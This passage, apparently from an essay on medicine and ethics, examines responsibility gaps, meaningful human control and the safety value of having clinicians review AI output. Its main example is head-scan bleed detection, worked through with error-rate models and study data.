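Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which AI can weaken.

Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong. When the hospital's new scanner caused the detector to miss small bleeds, the vendor did not know about the scanner, the purchasing department did not know that it mattered, and the radiologist had seen too few errors to suspect a pattern. If a patient dies, each of them may have a fair excuse, even though better communication would have prevented the death.

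Moral accountability is the ordinary expectation that people can explain their actions when others ask, whether or not anyone is to blame. The paper's clinical example is a doctor who bases a diagnosis on a system that neither she nor its designers can fully explain. If the patient asks why she reached that diagnosis, she has no real answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people should want this kind of responsibility because explaining our actions helps us understand them.

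Public accountability requires people in public roles to justify their conduct to a body that can question and judge them. Suppose a public hospital uses software that clears normal scans, and a parliamentary committee asks why it accepts the present rate of missed bleeds. The rate depends on a threshold that the vendor's engineers chose, and the vendor treats the details as a trade secret, so the hospital's managers cannot explain the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar problem in the United States, where private contractors could not or would not explain the failures of software that allocated welfare benefits.

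Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. People may fail to meet it because they do not see it as theirs. A software engineer may think only about average accuracy, while a radiologist who notices repeated misses may assume that the vendor already knows. Others know their duty but lack the training or the strength to act on it. A junior doctor may realise that she should open the scans the software has cleared, but give up when her manager complains about the backlog.

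A radiologist's signature helps with some of the four more than others. If she has studied the scan, she can explain the diagnosis to the patient, but she cannot tell a parliamentary committee how the vendor chose its threshold. Her signature may even encourage engineers and managers to think that safety is her job.

### Meaningful human control

One response to the responsibility gap is to design systems to stay under "meaningful human control". The phrase became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons, and in 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for a ban on weapons that lack such control. That year, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a general definition. They extended John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions to cover groups of people who act through technology.

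Their definition has two conditions. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) applies them to medicine. The tracking condition requires the system, which includes the staff and their rules as well as the software, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour changes when their intentions, values or norms do. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the system to understand what the technology can do and to recognise that they are morally responsible for its behaviour. Neither condition requires a person to approve each output.

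To test tracking in the head-scan example, we can change a reason and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Suppose two patients have identical scans, but one of them takes blood thinners and fell an hour ago. An emergency doctor would want her scan read first. If the software ranks scans by the image alone, it gives both the same priority, and the queue fails the test unless a doctor can move hers up. A radiologist who reads every scan alongside the referral note can respond to the difference, even though the software doesn't receive the note. When the software clears scans by itself, people have to build their reasons into the system beforehand. The hospital could set a cautious threshold, because a missed bleed is worse than an unnecessary reading, and could send the scans of all patients on blood thinners to a radiologist. This works only for reasons someone thought of in advance.

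Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and feel responsible for it. The vendor's engineer may know that the detector is weak in the brain's fluid-filled chambers, while the hospital's medical director accepts responsibility for the software without knowing this, so neither satisfies the condition. A radiologist satisfies it if she knows about the weakness and regards the diagnosis as her own. The reading queue can fail the condition even in a careful department, because radiologists may feel responsible for their reports but not for the order in which the scans reached them. For software that clears scans on its own, a clinical safety lead could meet the condition if she chose the threshold, knows the miss rate, checks samples of cleared scans and accepts responsibility for the missed bleeds.

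On this definition, a well-run autonomous set-up may be under more meaningful human control than one in which a radiologist signs a draft every few seconds. This weakens the use of meaningful human control as a reason to keep a human in the loop.

The definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant, which is especially hard to settle in health care. In *Outgrowing the infancy?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun summarise their 2023 review of the concept in health. They found a few detailed accounts of particular uses, but other work treated the idea superficially, and nobody had yet worked out how to apply it across the sector. They note that nurses, patients and relatives are involved as well as doctors and designers, and that all have their own values. They also warn of "MHC-washing", in which people attach the label to a product without changing how anyone controls it. They suggest looking separately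 at how people enable, exercise and evaluate control. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio agree that patients should have some control, but object that the review does not say when anyone has it.

### When nobody hears the reasons

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that tracking fails when a hospital discounts what patients and clinicians know. Their example is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. The vendor does not fully disclose how the system works, but the score reportedly rises when a patient travels a long way to a doctor or pharmacy, as many rural patients must. One woman with endometriosis, a painful disease, had to leave hospital because of a high score. She had no chance to explain herself, and her record turned out to include her pet's medication.

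Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call this epistemic injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker for wronging someone as a source of knowledge. They describe three ways it keeps a patient's reasons out of the system. Staff may treat the patient as a source of data rather than as someone with something to say. Patients whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve may lose confidence in their ability to explain their illness. Others could explain it but keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen.

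Clinicians can lose control in a similar way. In principle a doctor may prescribe opioids despite a high NarxCare score, but she can face legal action or lose the right to practise if she does. Following the score is safer for her, even when she thinks it is wrong. She is still formally in charge, but the system no longer responds to her reasons.

This argument is conceptual and relies heavily on one American system, so it does not show how often control fails in this way. It still shows that patients need a way to correct the system, since nobody would have found the pet's medication without listening to the woman or checking her record. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio concede that patients' testimony may matter less in radiology, which is fair if the only question is whether an image shows blood. But a patient's report of a sudden, violent headache is a reason to read the scan sooner. A hospital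 that stopped listening to a patient because the AI reported a normal scan would make the mistake Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers deny that medical AI opens a responsibility gap. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) attributes this view to Daniel Tigard and Ezio Di Nucci without taking a side. They argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque tool has chosen to do so and should have taken its opacity into account. According to *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022), Tigard also compares AI to pets. We hold owners responsible for the damage their animals do, even when the owners had no direct control and could not have foreseen it.

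Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result, so clinicians who let software run a lottery for scarce resources are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that these clinicians had already decided to allocate by chance and handed over only the labour, whereas a radiologist who defers to the software uses it to work out what to do. They add that many people usually contribute to a medical outcome, so helping to cause a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for all of it.

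Alex London gave another reason for doubt in 2019, arguing that opacity is nothing new in medicine. Experienced doctors often judge a patient's condition as a whole and cannot say exactly how they did it. They also prescribe some drugs without knowing how those drugs work. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* (Ferlito, Segers and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view that, when our knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and checking its accuracy. Lang and colleagues answer that this begs the question by assuming that medicine's existing opacity is acceptable.

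Their answer is too brief. Most people accept drugs that nobody can fully explain if good trials show what the drugs do, so critics of opaque AI must explain the difference. London's point shows that opacity alone does not defeat the knowledge condition. A radiologist can know that a detector is reliable without knowing how it works, just as a doctor can know that a drug is effective. But the comparison depends on good evidence for the patients and equipment in question, which a hospital with a new scanner may not have. It also does not address control. A doctor who prescribes a poorly understood drug has still decided to give it to this patient, but nobody makes a comparable decision about a scan that the software clears alone.

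Other sceptics accept that gaps exist but doubt that they matter much. Ferlito and colleagues cite Peter Königs, who argues that anyone whose negligence or recklessness caused the harm is still to blame, and that we need not worry much about the remaining cases. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that we don't yet know what reasonable precautions are for AI. This reply is strong for a new detector, but will weaken as hospitals learn which checks work.

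Giubilini shows that much of the dispute depends on what "responsibility" means. He uses the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's account of answerability, under which a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to prevent it, even if they are not to blame. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to be behind it owes neither, because they had no duty to prevent that. Doctors have a duty to protect their patients, so a doctor who relied on a wrong diagnosis from AI must answer for it, although it may be a good answer that the software was more accurate than the doctor.

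Giubilini concludes that those who deny a responsibility gap are right only if responsibility means answerability or accountability rather than blame. Anyone who still sees a gap must say what more the doctor should have done. This seems right for the deferential radiologist, who cannot be blamed but should answer to the patient's family. Giubilini limits his analysis to cases where a human makes the final decision, though he thinks it could plausibly extend to whole health systems. When software clears a scan alone, no doctor chose to rely on it for that patient, so the people who chose to install it must answer for the decision.

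More radically, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### Sharing out the gaps

Lang and colleagues accept that the gaps are real and propose that people volunteer to fill them. They list four gaps of their own, according to what nobody may be able to do when a system is opaque:

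| Gap | What someone ought to do | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee where the system will err and prevent harm | Developers and their companies |
| Explanatory | Tell the patient how or why the system reached its result | Clinicians and their institutions |
| Retrospective accountability | Take responsibility for harm that has happened | Clinicians and their institutions |
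| Corrective | Prevent the same error from happening again | Developers and their companies |

Under the proposal, called shared responsibilization, people would accept responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. The radiologist would tell the patient that he relied on a tool that rarely makes mistakes, that doing so caused grave harm, and that he is sorry. His hospital would help cover the losses, and the developer would use the error to improve the software.

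Lang and colleagues argue that it is fair to ask blameless people to take responsibility, because everyone involved knew that the system was opaque and would sometimes be wrong. Developers chose to build it and hospitals chose to buy it, and both foresaw and accepted the resulting responsibility gap. Lang and colleagues call taking responsibility "forced supererogation", Shlomo Cohen's term for cases where an act is especially praiseworthy and wrong to omit, yet nobody who omits it deserves blame. Sharing responsibility also keeps it from falling on one unlucky doctor.

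This is a humane proposal, and the apology it describes would be better than a hospital's silence. But accepting responsibility does not supply the missing knowledge. A radiologist who can explain why the department uses the detector still cannot say why it missed this bleed. The proposal also divides responsibility too neatly. Developers may not know that a hospital has replaced its scanner, so the hospital must help anticipate errors. And because the scheme is voluntary, a vendor can decline, leaving no one to take on its share of the responsibility.

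Ferlito and colleagues spread responsibility more widely still. They draw on Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition of understanding people through their relationships with others, to argue for a collective, forward-looking responsibility to prevent harm, shared by developers, politicians, regulators, patients and ordinary citizens, among others. This fits the many-hands problem, but it carries a risk that Bleher and Braun describe. When many people could be responsible, each may wait for someone else to act, as bystanders sometimes do in an emergency. Bleher and Braun think responsibility gaps arise when institutions manage this diffusion badly, which is a good reason to give people specific duties, as Lang and colleagues do.

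### What naming a clinician achieves

Naming a responsible clinician fills the gap only if that person meets the knowledge and control conditions for the mistake in question, so demanding that someone be named is not enough. In the case of the woman with the thin bleed, a radiologist who had enough time, knew the software's weaknesses and missed the bleed through inattention is to blame, and the software's error is no excuse.

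Now suppose she had only a few seconds for each AI-drafted report. She could have studied any one scan carefully, but not all of them, and she had no reason to pick this one. She may be at fault for never objecting to the pace, but the managers who set it bear more of the responsibility. If instead the software sent the report out overnight and the hospital automatically printed her name on it, she knew nothing about the scan and could do nothing about it. Naming her as the person who answers for the report does not make her responsible for it. In law she could become a liability sink, someone who absorbs the blame for failures that others were better placed to prevent, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

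A defender of the practice might say that people often answer for things outside their control, as parents do for their children and heads of organisations do for their staff. Naming someone can help patients, because one person then has to meet them, find out what happened and report back. But this only works if that person has the access to investigate and the power to change something afterwards. A radiologist who can only repeat that the software found nothing gives the family very little. Blaming her also gives no incentive to the people who could have raised staffing or lowered the threshold.

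The decision to install the software is often a better place to look for responsibility. Lang and colleagues borrow Holly Smith's idea of a "benighting act", by which someone culpably puts themselves in a position to know less. They think that adopting an opaque system always involves some loss of insight, although refusing it leaves doctors with their own errors and biases. A radiologist on shift seldom decides whether to adopt the software. The people who bought it could ask for its miss rate, test it on local scans and refuse it if the results were poor. They could not know which patient's bleed it would miss, but they knew about the risk and had control over it.

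The accountability argument therefore supports naming, for each decision, a person who understands it and can change it. That person may be the radiologist for a scan she has read, or the clinical safety lead for a threshold that lets scans go unread. The argument does not by itself require a clinician to approve every output. Some missed bleeds will still be nobody's fault, as some are when radiologists work without software. In those cases the hospital owes the family an honest explanation of why it used the software, given by someone who took part in that choice.

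## The safety argument: the clinician as a check on the machine

The safety argument is that clinical AI makes mistakes, and a clinician who reviews its outputs can correct some of them before they harm a patient. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician in this role the "final filter". But reviewers sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. Whether review makes patients safer depends on how often clinicians correct the AI's mistakes and how often they introduce new ones.

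### What a clinician can add

Clinicians often have information that the software lacks. A bleed detector receives only the images, but the emergency doctor can see that one side of the patient's face is drooping, and the radiologist can read in the notes that she had brain surgery last month. If someone has filed the scan under the wrong name, the software may analyse the images correctly and still report on the wrong patient. A radiologist might catch the mistake by noticing that a 25-year-old's scan shows the shrunken brain of a much older person.

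*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors use information that an algorithm lacks. The study looked at emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine inputs to help decide which of these patients should stay in hospital. The researchers paired patients whose inputs were nearly identical, then repeatedly swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors had added only noise to the nine inputs, the swapped decisions would have matched the patients' actual needs about as well as the real ones did. The real decisions matched better, so the doctors were using information that the score left out. Yet the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. The result therefore supports combining the two, but it does not show that doctors should overrule the score whenever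 they disagree with it.

Clinicians can also recognise a case unlike those the software learned from. If a patient has a lot of surgical metal in the skull, the detector will usually still produce an output, but a radiologist can see that the scan is unusual and give the output less weight.

A third advantage is that people can stop a fault from repeating. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. One product placed 85 of its 110 false markings on the falx, a normal fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or on the nearby veins. A radiologist who has seen this a few times can quickly dismiss such a marking and report the pattern. This matters because these products are used on a large scale. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted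 Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) reports that three products processed 439,542 head scans in Moscow between April 2022 and December 2024. A fault that affected 1% of those scans would have produced about 4,400 wrong results.

Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that people notice such faults. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare call workers whose software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers took forward almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the rest. They used other information they had about the families.

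### When review reduces the error rate

Whether these advantages outweigh the reviewer's own mistakes depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, the error rate is

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the AI's errors that the reviewer leaves uncorrected, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add, so *d*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used the same formula in different symbols to study missed cancers in breast screening.

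Suppose a detector reads 2,000 head scans and gets 5% of them wrong, so 100 outputs are wrong and 1,900 are right. A radiologist corrects 40% of the errors, leaving 60. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs, she adds 57 new errors, and the total rises to 117. The final error rate is 5.85%, which is worse than the AI alone. If she changes only 1% of the correct outputs, she adds 19 errors, and the rate falls to 3.95%. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table:

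| AI error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*d*) | Correct outputs changed (*f*) | *d*/*f* | *d*/*f* must exceed | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 13 | 19 | 5.85% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 40 | 19 | 3.95% |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 40 | 99 | 1.59% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.3% | 133 | 99 | 0.90% |

The same radiologist who improves on an AI with a 5% error rate makes the results of one with a 1% error rate worse, even if she is equally careful, because she now sees far more correct outputs she could spoil for each error she could catch. Real detectors fall in this range. In the Stockholm study, the best product, made by the Israeli company Aidoc, was wrong on 56 of the 3,902 scans, or 1.4%, so a reviewer's *d*/*f* would have to exceed about 69 for the review to reduce errors. The other two products were wrong on 4.0% and 4.4%.

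Accurate AI may also make the reviewer worse at finding errors. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely fails, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how much AI output people can check, notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. If so, *d* falls as the required ratio rises. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes a related irony in medical diagnostics, where the people overseeing the AI are those whose mistakes it was supposed to overcome.

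Telling clinicians to be more sceptical will not necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Someone who raises the alarm on weaker evidence catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms, so both *d* and *f* rise. Reviewers need better information, more time or more skill to raise *d* without raising *f*. Clinicians can also be too sceptical. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's signals too little weight.

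The formula compares reviewed AI with AI acting alone. A hospital that now uses radiologists without AI needs to know whether adding the software would make them more accurate. The hospital could be better off with the software even if reviewed AI does no better than AI alone.

### Missed bleeds and false alarms

Counting errors treats a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose the detector's 100 errors consist of 20 missed bleeds and 80 false alarms. The radiologist who added 57 errors might have found 15 of the missed bleeds and removed 25 false alarms, while wrongly dismissing 2 real bleeds and adding 55 false alarms. There are now 117 errors, but only 7 are missed bleeds. If a missed bleed does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, total harm falls from 480 units to 250. In this example, review reduces total harm if a missed bleed is more than about 2.3 times as bad as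 a false alarm.

Weighting errors by harm can also show that review makes things worse. Suppose another radiologist has seen so many false alarms that he dismisses flags too readily. He removes 60 of the 80 false alarms, but he finds none of the 20 bleeds the AI missed and dismisses 10 that it flagged correctly. Total errors fall from 100 to 50, so he easily passes the *d*/*f* test and would seem to be doing well to a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy. But missed bleeds rise from 20 to 30, and total harm rises from 480 units to 620.

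The right weights are hard to set, partly because false alarms can also be dangerous. Järlevi and colleagues note that a false report of bleeding may lead doctors to withhold blood thinners from older patients, with severe consequences. False alarms also slow reading. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds when the software wrongly flagged a scan, which delays everyone further down the queue.

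Missed bleeds also differ in severity. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, the software missed 11 bleeds, and the researchers put 10 of them in the lowest severity class. The eleventh patient, aged 83, spent four days under observation and needed no operation. A reviewer who catches only bleeds like these prevents less harm than the count suggests. The formula also doesn't account for timing, so an error counts as corrected even if the radiologist finds the bleed after the patient has collapsed.

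### Mistakes that the AI and the clinician share

The radiologist's performance without AI gives the right estimate of *d* only if her errors are independent of the software's. In that case, if she normally finds 86% of bleeds, she should also find about 86% of those the software misses. Strigini and colleagues show that the chance of both missing a case is the product of their separate chances plus a covariance term, which is positive when the cases that are hard for one also tend to be hard for the other.

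The Stockholm data show a large effect of this kind. The first radiologist to read each scan, usually a trainee, missed 24 of the 176 known bleeds, and one of the weaker products missed 64. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 9 of the same bleeds, but both missed 21. The first readers and Aidoc's product would have shared about 2 misses if their errors had been independent, but they shared 7. The first readers found 86% of the known bleeds but only 59% (10 of 17) of those that Aidoc's product missed. These numbers are small, and the true overlap may be larger, because the 176 would not include a bleed that every reader and every product missed.

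In Moscow, Khoruzhaya and colleagues examined 1,101 scans with bleeding, which radiologists had read with access to the AI's results. The software missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, but none was missed by both. This is encouraging, but the experts who decided which scans showed bleeding could see both the radiologist's report and the AI's result, which may have made them less likely to discover a bleed that both had missed.

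In Stockholm, the radiologists never saw the software's output, so the shared errors must have come from the scans. Most of the bleeds people missed were very small and shallow, and lay over the surface of the brain. A reviewer who does see the output can also copy its mistakes. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured this influence in 19 veterinary radiologists who checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The software displayed a red flag when its confidence in a finding reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above this threshold but 20% of those just below it. The software's confidence was almost the same for both sets of findings, so the flag probably accounts for much of the difference.

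### Changing how the review works

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) regard clinicians' vigilance as an unreliable safeguard and suggest design strategies to make it more effective. Hospitals can change who looks at a scan, when, and what that person sees first, and each choice affects *d* and *f*.

One option is for the radiologist to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's output. Strigini and colleagues thought this would better protect the reader's own judgment, but doubted that readers would always follow the procedure. Fogliato and colleagues enforced it for 8 of their 19 participants by hiding the output until each had finished a first reading. On findings where radiologists usually agree, these participants were right in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw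 the output at once. But they also contradicted 6% of its correct outputs, compared with 4%. On these figures, *d* and *f* both rise, and reading first reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time.

The differences are small and uncertain, and the participants were reading unusually difficult images of animals. Still, the experiment suggests why reading first can help less than expected. Once participants had committed to a reading, they rarely changed it, revising only 70 of 10,560. The procedure protected them from the AI's mistakes but also kept them from benefiting when it was right. Final diagnoses in both groups were less accurate overall (91% and 90%) than the AI alone (94%).

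Selective review sends the clinician only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software reports low confidence on 200 of the 2,000 scans, and those 200 contain 60 of its 100 errors. Its error rate on these scans is 30%, so *d*/*f* has to exceed only 2.3. The radiologist with *d* = 40% and *f* = 3% would correct 24 errors and add about 4, leaving 80 errors, compared with 117 if she reviewed every scan. She might do better than this, since she has more time for each scan and errors are no longer rare. But nobody reviews the 40 errors for which the software reported high confidence, and it can report high confidence in a wrong answer when a case is unlike its training data. A hospital could reduce this risk by also sending every unusual scan to a radiologist.

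A variation is to withhold the AI's advice in some cases, so that the clinician has nothing to copy. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a strategy of this kind for reducing automation bias. They also want systems to have rules for abstaining or passing a case to someone else when the input falls outside the conditions in which the system was tested.

Adding a second reader can help or hurt, depending on how the hospital settles disagreements. Suppose two radiologists each have *d* = 40% and *f* = 3%, and their errors are independent. If either can overrule the AI alone, together they correct 64% of its errors but wrongly change 5.9% of its correct outputs, and the final error rate is 7.4%. If both must agree to overrule it, they correct only 16% of its errors but wrongly change less than 0.1% of its correct outputs, and the final error rate is 4.3%.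 Real readers share some errors, so a second reader would make less difference, especially if she knows what the first one decided.

In another arrangement, the AI and a person read each image independently, and a second person settles any disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* reconstructed this process from separate readings of eye photographs. The process greatly reduced repeated human reading and remained reliable for two retinal diseases, but for a third the results depended on which people did the reading. Arbitration also cannot catch a mistake that the AI and the first human reader both make.

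### Why the argument depends on measurement

If a hospital found that its radiologists added more harm than they removed, the dignity argument would still be a reason for a doctor to decide on treatment, and the accountability argument would still be a reason for someone to answer for the decision. The safety argument, however, would be a reason to change the review or end it. Some critics of routine review go further and propose letting well-tested systems act alone. Human reviewers do not necessarily reduce errors, so a regulator who requires review for safety is predicting something about *e*, *d* and *f*, and could be wrong.

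Studies that only calculate how a human and an AI would perform together cannot confirm this prediction. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that Aidoc's software would raise the first reader's detection rate from 86% to 96% without adding any false alarms. They assumed that the radiologist would accept every correct flag and reject every wrong one. They call the result an upper limit and expect some decline in practice.

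Measuring only *d* isn't enough either. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model to advise clinicians. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these reached the final record. The other 48 did not, so *d* was at most about 42% for these recommendations. But these figures don't show how often clinicians rejected good advice, so we can't tell from them whether the final decisions were better than the model's own.

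To estimate both quantities for head scans, a hospital would have to save the AI's output and the radiologist's final report, then ask experts who have seen neither to read a sample of the same scans. The sample must include scans on which the software and the radiologist agreed, because they may both have made the same mistake. The hospital would also need to repeat the test after a software update or a change in staffing, since either could make a useful check harmful.

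## The case against relying on a supervising clinician

A radiologist cannot tell what share of the software's errors she catches, because the ones she misses look like correct results. Her hospital could find out, but it has little reason to try if regulators accept her sign-off as the safeguard. Critics of relying on a supervising clinician mostly agree on this but disagree about what to do. Some would make hospitals and developers responsible for keeping AI safe. Others would let a system act alone wherever testing shows it is good enough, especially where no clinician is available to supervise it.

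### Responsibility without the means

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds what she judges to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may undergo unnecessary and even harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

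When a clinician disagrees with the software, accepting its output is the easier choice, since few people will ask why she ordered a biopsy after the software flagged a possible problem. Doctors face a similar dilemma when a colleague disagrees with them, but the colleague can explain what she saw, and they can look at the screen together.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on a supervising clinician moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention. It also treats different products alike. Regulators review diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but the risk scores in emergency departments are often built locally without regulatory review. Generative AI in primary care is also often general-purpose and unregulated, so the clinician may be the only check on either.

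Abulibdeh and colleagues also think clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning AI outputs. Their other two reasons against relying on a supervising clinician would hold even in a well-staffed hospital. AI can amplify existing inequities in health care on a scale that no single biased doctor could match, and oversight by one supposedly neutral reviewer tends to miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

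A single reviewer would miss such harms, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a detector misses 10% of bleeds overall but 30% in elderly women from one ethnic minority, who make up 3% of patients with bleeding. A radiologist who reads 2,000 head scans a year, 9% of them with a bleed, sees about five bleeds in these women. The software misses one or two of them, when she would expect it to miss none or one, and that difference is too small to reveal a pattern, however vigilant she is. A group of hospitals with 50 such radiologists would have about 270 of these bleeds a year, and the software would miss 81 instead of the expected 27. The hospitals could easily see the problem if they recorded ethnicity and compared miss rates between patient groups.

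Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinical teams treat the AI as one input to a shared discussion, that community-owned bodies have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and that liability shift from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The first proposal fits the problem least well, because discussion takes time that clinicians are said to lack. The second needs a rule for hard cases, such as a detector that works less well for one group but still finds more of that group's bleeds than unaided radiologists do. Suspending it would harm the patients the community body wants to protect.

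### Nine jobs for one human

We can't judge whether a human in the loop is doing a good job without knowing what the job is, and policymakers rarely specify it. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of American and European law across many fields, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles a regulator might intend the human to play. The examples in the last column apply these roles to the head scan.

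| Role | Purpose | Head-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the output to the case, counter bias | A radiologist finds a bleed that the software missed |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Staff go back to reading scans in order of arrival |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A doctor explains to the family why she advises against surgery |
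| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A doctor who has examined the patient decides on treatment |
| Accountability | Provide someone to hold liable or censure | A radiologist's name appears on the report |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Managers cite the signature when an inspector asks about safety |
| Friction | Slow the system down | No report goes out until a radiologist opens the scan |
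| "Warm body" | Preserve human jobs | The department keeps its radiology posts |
| Interface | Link the system to the people who use it | A nurse tells the patient what the AI found |

A radiologist who signs a draft every few seconds fills the accountability and stand-in roles well but hardly fills the corrective role. The roles can also conflict. Friction from a human who slows a system down is useful when speed causes the harm, as it can in financial trading, but a patient with an expanding bleed needs fast treatment. In an interview with Michigan Law, his university's law school, Nicholson Price contrasts asking a clinician to explain results kindly with asking her to check their accuracy. A hospital that wants her to do both has to give her the time and training for each task.

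People and machines change each other's performance, so a human supervisor may not supply what the machine lacks. Lawmakers often assume that one will, a mistake Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, which must have seemed the safe choice. He did not know that manual mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering to one another without realizing it. The ship hit another vessel, ten sailors died, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide.

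Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. They want regulators to specify the human's role and then regulate the whole system, including its design, its staff and the organisation around them. They say regulators have done this with some success for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

In his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight often legitimises faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them. A hospital that would refuse to buy a detector with a 15% miss rate might accept it on the assurance that a radiologist checks everything, even if those checks are ineffective. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight is effective, then submit both to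 public approval.

An example in Crootof and colleagues' article supports Green's argument but also shows why governments keep adding humans. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Auditors found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved and 44% when one was. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers appear to have prevented many false accusations. But a system whose accusations are wrong 44% of the time even after review should never have been running. After a class action, the state's remedy was to involve a human in every case.

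### What institutions would do instead

Under institutional oversight, a hospital would test the software on its own patients before anyone acted on its output. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of the patients' symptoms. A doctor who reviews one X-ray at a time would struggle to discover this. Buyers can't rely on the paperwork either, since fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data.

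Someone then has to keep measuring the AI's performance. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) argues that errors in medical AI often go unnoticed, and that the usual reports to the FDA don't cover poor performance in particular groups. A hospital that does notice a problem has no obvious way to tell others.

Random audits are the usual proposal for systems that work without review, but they need large samples. The detector in the five-month test missed 58 bleeds. If it had been clearing scans alone, an audit of one in ten cleared scans would have found about six of them. If the miss rate then doubled, the next five months' audit would find about twelve. Chance could produce much of that difference, so the hospital might need most of a year to be sure something had gone wrong.

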